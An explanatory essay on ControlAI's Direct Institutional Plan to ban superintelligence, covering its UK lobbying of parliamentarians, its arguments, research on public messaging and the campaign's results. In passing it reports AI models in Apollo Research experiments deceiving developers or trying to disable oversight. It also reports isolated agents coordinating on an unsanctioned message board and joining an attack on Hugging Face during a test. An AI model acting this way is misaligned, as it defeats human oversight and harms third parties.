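# ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan for banning superintelligence

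## What the Direct Institutional Plan is

The Direct Institutional Plan (DIP) is a political strategy for stopping anyone from building superintelligent AI. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group that began its lobbying in the United Kingdom, published it in March 2025. Under the plan, campaigners meet legislators and other officials individually, explain why they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask each one to take a public position. ControlAI hopes that if enough officials do so, countries will ban the development of superintelligence, and that enough national bans will lead to an international one.

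ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the web page that sets out the strategy, defines superintelligence as AI systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". Such systems would be far more capable than AI that matches a skilled person at most tasks, though ControlAI thinks companies might build them within a few years. Its fear starts from how modern AI is made. Developers set up a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts it over huge quantities of data until it performs well, so nobody writes the system's behaviour line by line. The result is a mass of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code, and a developer may not know that a system has picked up aims nobody intended. People can catch and correct a weak system that misbehaves, but ControlAI doubts that anyone could correct one that outthinks everybody. ControlAI's *About Us* says, "We do not know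 how to control AI vastly more powerful than us". The AI would not have to be conscious or malicious for the argument to hold, as long as it was very capable and had the wrong goal, and there was no reliable way to find that out first.

### ControlAI and its people

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023 and is its chief executive. According to *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, the group ran three campaigns in quick succession up to mid-2024, one of them against deepfakes, and began working only on extinction risk at the end of that year. It had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. In the UK it is a private company limited by guarantee, and in the US it is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby freely but cannot receive tax-deductible donations.

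The plan originated with Gabriel Alfour, a computer scientist who once designed a programming language and ran a software consultancy. Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Is AI going to ruin everything* (2025) introduces him as an adviser to ControlAI who grew worried about AI after using GPT-3, an early large language model. In the interview, Alfour describes AI mainly as something that speeds up technological progress, which was already too fast for the institutions meant to manage it. He says AI that automates its own research could make progress jump too suddenly for anyone to react.

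Alfour also links ControlAI to Conjecture, an AI safety company. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, he founded the company with Connor Leahy and Sid Black in March 2022. He also "helped Andrea Miotti found ControlAI", according to his staff profile there, *Gabriel Alfour*. Longterm Wiki goes further and calls ControlAI an offshoot of Conjecture. The two organizations certainly share people, and the overlap grew when Leahy, who ran Conjecture until 2026 according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, became ControlAI's US director. Leahy now lobbies Congress for a ban on superintelligence, but he also helped build its distant forerunners. He and Black earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer community that built and released some of the largest open-source language models of their day.

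### From a book to a campaign

Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport set out the policies before the plan existed, in *A Narrow Path*, a book published in October 2024. *A Narrow Path* takes the extinction risk as given and describes an adequate response in three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries pass laws and set up institutions that keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, "Stability", international bodies keep those national measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers build a proper science of intelligence and use it to develop powerful AI that stays under human control. The 20-year period is meant to allow time for that science.

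This left open how to get a government to do any of it, and ControlAI tested its answer on the UK Parliament. Sources disagree on when the pilot began. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) dates the first briefings to September 2024 and systematic ones to November. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the group's work with UK parliamentarians, did most of this briefing in person. A post signed Andrea (2026), in which Miotti summarises the group's results, counts from December 2024. December fits best with the plan's claim of more than 20 supporters "in less than three months", if the plan was launched in March 2025, as Longterm Wiki says. Either way, ControlAI had a few months of experience and a short list of supporters when it announced that the approach worked and invited others to copy it.

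### Two steps and four policies

The plan has two steps:

1. Design policies that target the development of superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it.
2. Inform "every relevant person in the democratic process" and convince them to take a stance on these policies.

ControlAI means the second step literally. Its list of relevant people includes ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society as well as lawmakers. ControlAI presents the plan's simplicity as a virtue, and in *Designing the DIP* it prefers this route to others because the plan is public and can use as many people as want to join.

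For the first step ControlAI wrote policy briefs for individual countries, with four measures that a national government could adopt at once.

The most obvious prohibition is on deliberately developing superintelligence. A company could easily get round this by saying that it was only making its next model somewhat better, so the briefs also prohibit certain dangerous capabilities and precursors. ControlAI's examples are automated AI research and hacking. An AI that can do AI research might improve its successors faster than people can follow, and one that can hack might break out of the computers that confine it. How much such a rule covers depends on its definitions. The equivalent rule in *A Narrow Path*, against AIs improving other AIs, covers only "found systems", meaning software produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand. That excludes ordinary software but includes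 the models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, so the rule would affect most of the AI that people now use.

The third measure would require companies to demonstrate, before running an AI, that it will not use the forbidden capabilities. Many safety rules apply when a product goes on sale, but this one would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The fourth measure is a licensing system for advanced AI development, which would allow a regulator to refuse a license.

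ControlAI accepts that no single country can keep superintelligence from being built elsewhere, so it wants the first countries to pass national laws and then press for a treaty.

### How the UK Parliament handles such proposals

The plan has gone furthest in the UK, where ControlAI briefs members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. It counts them all as parliamentarians, though their powers differ. The Commons has 650 elected members, called MPs. Members of the Lords, called peers, are unelected and can revise and delay most bills, but the Commons can usually overrule them. The devolved legislatures are the Scottish Parliament, the Senedd in Wales and the Northern Ireland Assembly, which make law on matters such as health and education. A member of the Senedd, for example, can add their name to a campaign but cannot vote on a bill at Westminster.

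Ministers introduce most of the bills that become law, and the government, which normally has a majority in the Commons, controls most of the timetable. Other members have two main ways to change the law. They can table an amendment, which is a proposed change to a bill that is already going through Parliament, or they can introduce a private member's bill, which is open to any MP or peer who is not a minister. An amendment can use the time the government has already set aside for the bill, but it rarely passes if ministers oppose it.

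The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and Alex Sobel MP introduced in September 2026, faces the same odds as any other backbencher's bill. The Commons usually sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for private members' bills, and MPs who win places in an annual ballot get priority on those days. An MP without a place can use the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a speech of up to ten minutes in favour of a new bill, at a time of day when the chamber is often full. An opponent may then speak for the same length of time before the House decides whether to let the MP introduce the bill. The House often agrees without a vote, but this only allows the bill to be introduced, and it then waits behind other bills for time on a Friday. Opponents can keep talking until the time runs out, and a single shout of "object" is enough to block a bill that the House has not had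 time to debate. Bills that have not passed by the end of the session generally lapse. The private members' bills that become law nearly always have the government's support or at least its tolerance, and MPs mostly use the Ten Minute Rule to publicise an idea.

### One legislator, from first email to amendment

The typical MP has never thought about superintelligence. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80–85 per cent of the parliamentarians in the early meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from asking a chatbot for help with tasks like writing a speech.

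ControlAI first contacts MPs by cold email. García Martínez started by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, and he had more luck than expected with cold emails. If an MP doesn't answer, ControlAI follows up more than once. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so not replying is weak evidence that the MP is indifferent.

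The briefing lasts about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. They start with a 2023 statement rather than their own claim that AI could kill everyone, because the MP would reasonably ask why a policy adviser should be believed on that. The statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. After showing the MP the list of signatories, the campaigners explain how developers train AI and why they cannot fully inspect the result. They may cite experiments by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, in which some models deceived their developers or tried to disable oversight to reach a goal the researchers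 had given them. They also compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which engineers and manufacturers have to prove safe before the public relies on them.

The campaigners are practiced at answering MPs' objections. If an MP suspects company bosses of hyping their product, the campaigners point to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who were ready to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would step in if its AI became too dangerous. García Martínez suggests responding to such claims by asking whether boards always manage to prevent harm.

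Campaigners ask for a signature at the end of the meeting. The campaign statement is four sentences long. Its signatories acknowledge the experts' warning about extinction, welcome specialised AI for science and public services, and declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They then call on the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement does not mention a ban, so supporters are signing something milder than the policies in the plan's first step. García Martínez describes raising the case for prohibition more directly as parliamentarians came to understand the subject. The campaigners also try to leave each meeting with the name of a colleague who might be interested.

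After the MP signs, ControlAI wants them to speak publicly without a prepared text. It counts a speech, an article or a comment to a major news outlet as a public declaration only if the legislator explicitly mentions extinction risk from AI or the need to prevent superintelligence, and only if ControlAI had briefed them beforehand. Miotti and colleagues compare the sequence to a sales funnel, in which each stage has a number that they say they could assign a new graduate to raise.

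A lone MP's next step is less obvious. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then the briefings have suggested actions earlier. An MP can question ministers, seek a debate or table an amendment. By March 2026 one supporter had tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would recognise superintelligent AI as a threat to national security and provide for switching systems off in an emergency. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, eleven MPs co-sponsored it. They ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, both of whom had signed the campaign statement.

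### Carrying out the plan without ControlAI

The plan invites any citizen or organisation to make the case for banning superintelligence to officials in their own country, without needing ControlAI's permission. ControlAI has built tools to help them. The simplest is an online form for writing to one's representatives. MPs pay attention to their constituents, and ControlAI partly credits such messages for its support in the UK. A service called Microcommit offers small tasks to people who can spare five minutes a week. In the US, ControlAI also runs Citizens Chapters, local groups that meet in person.

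Others have begun to produce their own materials. Torchbearer Community runs Democracy in Practice, which shares the plan's initials and trains citizens to meet legislators about extinction risk from AI. A one-page *Cheat Sheet* lists this training among its recommended resources. The sheet is part of a kit from Torres (2026), an individual who drew on material from ControlAI and from PauseAI, another campaign group. The kit also includes a briefing paper to hand over, but the sheet is only for the visitor. It contains an agenda for a 30-minute meeting, replies to common objections, and the request to make at the end. Its do's and don'ts come from "140+ congressional briefings", which appear to be García Martínez's meetings with UK parliamentarians.

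## The argument for briefing legislators directly

ControlAI could have spent its money on technical research, on lawsuits or on getting its people hired by governments. Its case for spending it on meetings with legislators is spread over several texts and comes down to five premises:

1. Only a prohibition addresses the whole problem of superintelligence.
2. Legislators lack information about the problem, and need little persuading once they have it.
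3. Campaigners should say plainly that superintelligence could cause human extinction.
4. Asking for a ban does not cost more attainable measures.
5. National bans can lead to an international one.

Accepting one of these claims doesn't require accepting the others. Someone who is sure that superintelligence would kill everybody can still think that lobbying British MPs is a poor way to prevent it.

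### 1. Only a prohibition addresses the whole problem

Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that even if a scientist worked out how to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without the solution. On this view, safety research cannot be enough, because somebody with the power to stop a project also has to use that power.

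In *Designing the DIP*, ControlAI sets four tests for judging rival plans. A plan should be strategic, meaning it would solve the entire problem if it succeeded. It should be public, with its backers saying openly what they believe and what they are doing. It should be scalable, so that more people and money keep improving it. It should also be democratic, working through elected institutions rather than bypassing them.

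ControlAI argues that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does not meet the first criterion. It says evaluators build and improve tests, hoping that one will eventually detect a very dangerous model, and then pass the result to a company or government that may do nothing about it.

METR did propose a next step in 2023. Then called ARC Evals, it urged companies to commit in advance to what they would do at each level of capability, including halting development if their safeguards fell behind. Several large developers then adopted policies of this kind. But the policies are voluntary, which worries ControlAI. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post written with Miotti, gives an example. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its AIs had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its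 own framework. About a week later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that makes such assessments.

The evaluators' findings in 2026 nevertheless make ControlAI's charge look too harsh. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who want superintelligence stopped, link to METR's investigation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) as evidence that things were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers to 16 questions about the attack, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Without such investigations, campaigners would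 have much less to show a sceptical legislator. METR still can't forbid anything, so ControlAI is right that detection alone doesn't stop a company. That is a reason to have both evaluators and campaigners, but it seems odd to criticise an organisation for doing only one of those jobs.

The plan also struggles to meet its own first test. ControlAI criticizes strategies that leave the hardest part to someone else, but its own campaigners can only ask legislators to take a stance. Governments then have to turn those stances into laws, and other governments have to follow.

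ControlAI argues that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, has an undemocratic strategy. It says that Open Philanthropy expects superintelligence soon and tries to ensure that "responsible" people build it. ControlAI points to a grant to OpenAI that came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, and to Karnofsky's family ties with Anthropic's leadership. It also cites over $80 million in funding for CSET, a think tank that placed several fellows in the US Department of Commerce. ControlAI adds that the strategy can't scale because there are only so many influential jobs.

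A defender of the strategy can argue from the same forecast. If somebody will build superintelligence whatever campaigners do, it matters a great deal who does, and a funder that thinks a ban is out of reach would be reckless to ignore that question. Supplying governments with advisers is also not obviously undemocratic, since elected officials can refuse their advice. ControlAI is itself a small private group trying to persuade legislators. It does so more openly, which is a real difference, but its test of being public already covers that.

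The four tests are for judging plans, and they don't show that the law has to be a ban. Miotti's argument requires an authority that can stop a dangerous project. A regulator that can refuse licences could do that too, if it were willing to refuse them.

### 2. Legislators lack information, not persuasion

Alfour made this case most forcefully in a February 2026 essay. He describes political work as a pipeline with four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He thinks persuasion is the easiest step. Most legislators have never heard of superintelligence, he says, and when they learn that it might kill everyone, themselves included, they care without further prompting. ControlAI therefore put most of its effort into attention and information, and was only moving on to action when he wrote the essay. He says most AI policy groups instead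 treat persuasion as the bottleneck, so they worry about looking respectable and about the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can safely discuss.

In the essay, Alfour also accuses people in AI safety of repeatedly finding sophisticated alternatives to telling politicians about the risk of extinction, such as taking safety jobs at AI companies, working on evaluations, or writing policy papers that don't mention it. He calls this pattern "the Spectre" and blames it for a lost decade.

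He has some evidence on his side. One in three of the lawmakers whom García Martínez had briefed by May 2025 signed the campaign statement when asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a small survey of 89 people, taken before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about Soares's book on extinction from AI. Newcomers to the subject became more concerned, but experts did not. The audience chose to come, and Soares was hardly a neutral investigator, but the result suggests that information changes the views of people new to the subject without settling the matter for those who already know the arguments.

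Some commenters on the essay congratulated Alfour on getting much further than they had expected, but others were critical. The most persistent critic looked up five MPs at random from the list of supporters and found one speech about superintelligence, by Ben Lake. The other four had said nothing about AI or had talked about issues like deepfakes and data centres. The critic added that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harms of chatbots that same month, so a few dozen signatures may show only that many MPs dislike AI. The critic also noted that Lake's speech relied heavily on Apollo Research's experiments, the sort of work Alfour was disparaging.

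Alfour replied that he meant only that experts had been wrong to tell ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction. The critic conceded that the experts might have been wrong, but said Alfour was also condemning everyone who had chosen other work, and for that he needed evidence that ControlAI's approach does better than theirs. The critic seems right. It is useful to know that politicians will listen, but a donor can't decide from that alone whether to give the next million to briefings or to evaluations.

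Another commenter argued that information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that legislators have to be convinced of the underlying worldview before they will pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour answered that he wants a series of public, verifiable actions, each harder and more important than the last. That is a sensible way to run a campaign, but only the later, harder actions can show whether he is right about persuasion.

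The US Congress gives some reason to doubt that legislators who are alarmed by AI will support restricting it. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI. A year later he was co-chairing a House task force on AI but was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down, because nobody had told him specifically enough what harm a law would prevent.

He had also heard from the other side. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, and takes it as a reason to send more advocates. It is one, but the lobbying also makes it harder to rely on informing legislators without persuading them. An MP who has met only ControlAI may accept its account of the risk because no one has offered another, but will hear the companies' account before any serious vote.

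### 3. Extinction should be stated plainly

ControlAI's first reason is honesty. It complains that people who feared extinction from AI spent a decade playing down the risk to outsiders. Its example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 technical paper that does not mention extinction. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, later a US government safety official, wrote it with colleagues, and both discussed extinction in less public places. A paper for machine-learning researchers may not need to cover everything its authors believe, but a campaigner who wants a ban because of extinction and talks to a legislator only about deepfakes is hiding the reason for the request.

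The second reason is that plain speaking works. When ControlAI showed its draft statement to staffers and MPs, they said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez almost believed them but kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed. One explanation comes from *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. The essay argues that listeners notice embarrassment, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the claim teaches them to dismiss it. This advice has a limit, because listeners also notice when a speaker treats something as obvious that isn't obvious to them.

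The best-known evidence against the extinction message comes from people who take the risk seriously. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They tested the messages in a survey of 1,063 people in the US on two days in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and the least compelling. This kept them from rating every message highly, and the roughly 16,000 answers give a fairly clear ranking.

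The jobs theme came first, and the children theme also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their lives.

Social Change Lab, a research group, got a similar result in Britain with a different method. In a randomised trial published in March 2026, 3,467 adults read about various harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the index, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14.

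This is decent evidence about what moves the public, but it doesn't refute ControlAI. Both studies compare harms with one another, and a message that ranks last can still move some people. The American respondents saw short lines of text, whereas a parliamentarian gets a 45-minute briefing and can ask questions. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the remedy. Still, ControlAI can't ignore public opinion, because constituents' emails helped it win support among MPs, and those constituents are the public that the two studies describe.

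A third piece of research, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes two rounds of US focus groups in which participants reacted to scripted messages as they heard them. In July, participants heard that catastrophe was worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of, and risks that had sounded like conjecture now seemed real to them. ControlAI's briefings open with a statement signed by the heads of AI companies, among others. If British Conservatives react as American conservatives did, the attack might make a better opening.

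Engagious' script began with familiar problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and worked up to catastrophe. That order is compatible with honesty, as long as the campaigner goes on to discuss extinction. Leaving extinction out altogether would be riskier. The participants backed six policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, but none of the six was a ban on superintelligence. People who are worried about jobs may well demand laws about jobs, and it is hard to see how a campaign could get from those laws to a prohibition without explaining what the prohibition is for. Defenders of the concrete approach can point to Britain's Online Safety Act. Public anger about a teenager's death helped bring it about, and it now covers far more than the harm that started the debate, though it still regulates products that companies are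 free to build.

### 4. Asking for a ban does not cost more attainable measures

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. In survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. Attention in a legislature may work differently, because time there is scarce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

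Some sympathisers worry more about polarisation. If one party adopts the ban, the other may turn against AI safety as a whole, as happened with climate policy in the US. The UK campaign shows little sign of this so far. García Martínez expected meetings with Labour and Conservative members to feel different, but found that a background in computer science, or even seniority, mattered more than party. The danger is greater in the US. The IAPP relays a report that Bernie Sanders, a prominent left-wing senator, plans a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. Engagious found that conservatives would grudgingly accept specific safety rules but distrusted "more regulation" in general, and a broad pause proposed by Sanders could easily sound like more regulation to them. But Miotti points out that Susan Rice, a Democratic national security adviser,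 and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both called for a prohibition in 2025.

A ban might also provoke the industry into fighting harder. García Martínez cites reports that technology companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million for the 2026 midterm elections, to unseat politicians they see as insufficiently supportive of AI development. But they can see a politician that way for backing even quite modest rules. Moderation doesn't seem to protect politicians much, so the reported spending is weak evidence against asking for more.

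A successful ban could also do harm. Superintelligence might cure diseases, and if it turned out to be controllable, every year of delay would mean deaths that it could have prevented. ControlAI would still allow specialised AI, though whether a law can separate that from superintelligence depends on the law's definitions. ControlAI's underlying answer is that nobody would benefit from a system that has escaped human control. That argument is much less persuasive to someone who puts the chance of losing control at one in a thousand than to someone who thinks it is likely.

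Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, raises a different problem with a ban that lasts until superintelligence is proven safe. He doubts that anyone could prove it safe without building it. As the Marketing AI Institute summarises his argument, governments would then have to set up a sanctioned institution to build it, which would leave them in sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. *A Narrow Path* is open to this objection because its last phase includes building powerful AI. A permanent ban would avoid the problem but give up the benefits of superintelligence.

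The UK campaign provides little evidence on whether calling for a ban crowds out smaller measures, because for most of its life it asked supporters to back something smaller. Alfour and García Martínez seem to differ on when to settle for less. Alfour would leave practical compromises until all politicians have been informed. García Martínez advises campaigners to decide early which parts of a policy are essential, and not to lose the whole policy over a minor part. García Martínez's approach is more likely to produce a law in the meantime.

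### 5. National bans lead to an international one

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, former UK defence secretary Des Browne argues that all states share an interest in preventing anyone from developing superintelligence, because nobody could control it and it would strip every state of its sovereignty. He wants Britain to ban it at home and then build a coalition of states that will do the same.

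If every government believed that superintelligence could not be controlled, none would race to build it. Each would expect building it to be a disaster for itself whatever its rivals did, and could safely ban it alone. But governments may not believe this. A government that sees a fair chance of controlling superintelligence also sees a chance to dominate the world with it, and fears that a rival will build it first. To such a government, a ban at home looks like surrender. The shared interest in a ban therefore depends on a shared belief that superintelligence cannot be controlled, and the plan has to spread that belief in Washington and Beijing as well as in London.

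Companies can move to avoid a ban that applies in only one country. A British ban would cover work done in Britain, including at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but Google could continue the same research in California. Britain would lose jobs and some influence over the technology, and the world might be no safer. Browne answers that Britain has led before, with the first AI safety summit in 2023 and the first government institute for testing AI models. But other countries could copy those without giving anything up.

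Miotti explains how a coalition might restrain countries outside it. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia in the US designs most of the chips. The data centres that train powerful AI use as much electricity as small cities and are visible to satellites. Members of the coalition could therefore detect a project and respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti warns that this ability will not last, because within a few years better algorithms and smaller chips may make it possible to build superintelligence with resources too small to monitor.

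Most of this leverage requires the United States, where Miotti concedes there is "minimal appetite" for international cooperation. The Trump administration responded to powerful new models in 2026 with voluntary pre-release reviews and export controls, which fall far short of a prohibition. Miotti replies that people were just as gloomy about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because several more countries have built nuclear weapons since then, whereas a ban on superintelligence may fail if even one country builds it. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked out the main text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between them. When smaller states took the lead, with the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, no nuclear-armed country joined.

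Two other proposals start with governments rather than individual legislators. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training any AI with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is less than outside estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Owners of anything larger than a small cluster of advanced chips would have to accept monitoring, and research that advances towards superintelligence would be illegal. People could keep using existing AI systems, but a serious drawback is that governments would police what scientists may study. The drafters admit that the political will does not yet exist and that progress in AI could make the limits less effective.

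The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, also wants the major powers to agree first, but its Plan A would slow superintelligence down rather than rule it out. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Plan A co-author Thomas Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. A government that still hopes to have superintelligence one day would have to give up less under this plan. The plan also relies on researchers learning to control the technology during the delay, and ControlAI refuses to count on that without a much longer halt.

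Starting with an agreement between Washington and Beijing avoids the worry about going first. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' focus groups feared that nothing would bind China if the US regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, so briefing senators is useful whether the bans or the agreement comes first. Briefing British peers matters mainly if other countries are willing to follow Britain.

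## What the campaign has obtained from legislators

ControlAI has persuaded many UK legislators to meet its staff and sign its statement, but it has not changed the law. ControlAI says it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed the statement. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence, which the government had already declined to do. These numbers are easy to confuse, and even people close to the campaign sometimes talk as if everyone who signed the statement wants a ban.

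### What supporters have agreed to

The signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* call for binding regulation, not a ban. Labour promised such regulation in 2024 and could keep that promise with a licensing scheme or compulsory safety tests. A Conservative with no strong views on superintelligence might sign mainly to complain that Labour had broken its promise. But the statement's warning about national and global security suggests a ban, since few people would knowingly allow a technology that endangers the whole world.

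Two short debates in the House of Lords in January 2026 give a better idea of what supporters want. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative who thanked ControlAI for help with his speech, opened the one on 8 January. He urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and to champion an international prohibition. Twelve people spoke besides the minister (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Nine of them are on ControlAI's list of supporters, but only Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith explicitly called for a prohibition. Baroness Cass said she agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said. Baroness Kidron talked mostly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, wanted an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence and better-coordinated global standards.

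Goldsmith said in the same debate that numerous parliamentarians, "including many in this Room today", had called for a prohibition. If he meant the campaign statement, he was wrong. Three weeks later Lord Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed a ban among its proposals. Both points were accurate, but a listener would probably have concluded that 100 parliamentarians wanted a ban.

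That second debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium on superintelligence, so peers had to address the idea directly. Of the ten who spoke before the minister, five favoured a moratorium or prohibition. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Lord Patel said moratoriums don't work. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first. Baroness Neville-Jones would have liked a moratorium but saw no chance of one in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. Four of the five in favour are on ControlAI's list, and none of the other five is. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that supporters are more willing to back a ban than the statement requires them to be.

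In the earlier debate, Baroness Harding suggested something like the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s recommended a 14-day limit on human embryo research, when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. Her suggestion appealed to both camps. Lord Hunt, who opened the second debate, cited it as a reason for Britain to take the lead, and Tarassenko preferred such a commission to a moratorium.

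ControlAI deserves some credit for the debates. According to Parallel Parliament, Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it for its support, and Baroness Ritchie had said in the earlier debate that she learned from its briefings that no technical solution was in sight. But some of these peers were worried long before ControlAI existed. Fairfax first spoke about the subject in the Lords in his 20s, and Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years. The campaign seems to have organised peers who were already concerned as well as persuading new ones.

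Neither debate ended in a vote. The ministers said that the government preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use and that its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Baroness Lloyd, replying to Hunt, offered no moratorium and would not speculate about future legislation.

### How fast the list has grown

ControlAI claimed more than 20 supporters in its first three months. It had 125 by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. In a July article, Sobel gave the latest figure for the coalition as "over 125", so growth may have slowed after May, unless he was using an old number.

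*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares this record with those of eight other British campaigns and ranks ControlAI among the fastest. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose this, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. Their figures for ControlAI come from its own reports, website and staff. The supporters' names are public, so anyone can check that list, but outsiders can't check the number of meetings in the same way.

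The choice of comparators also makes ControlAI look faster than it was. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of parliamentary groups it has worked with over 40 years. Only three of the eight campaigns had outside organisers asking MPs to put their names to a specific demand:

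- Zero Hour, which has campaigned since 2020 for a Climate and Nature Bill.
- The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on EU membership.
- The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 to get a binding climate law.

ControlAI's 125 supporters in 16 months work out at 7.8 a month, slightly more than the 7.3 MPs a month who joined the People's Pledge. But ControlAI's total includes members of the devolved legislatures, and without them the rate falls to 5.8. Even that includes peers, who make up about half of the Westminster supporters. Counting only MPs gives a different ranking:

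| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |

This comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, which was also recruiting peers and devolved members, with about three people on UK parliamentary work. Zero Hour's average covers more than five years, and campaigns usually win their easiest supporters early, so Zero Hour's first 16 months would make a better comparison. The People's Pledge started with 61 per cent public support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed up within ten days. The Big Ask's signatures were on an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that MPs sign freely and the Commons rarely debates. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and was warning of a danger that most MPs had never considered.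 Getting about 46 MPs to sign up is impressive, but it doesn't make the campaign one of the fastest.

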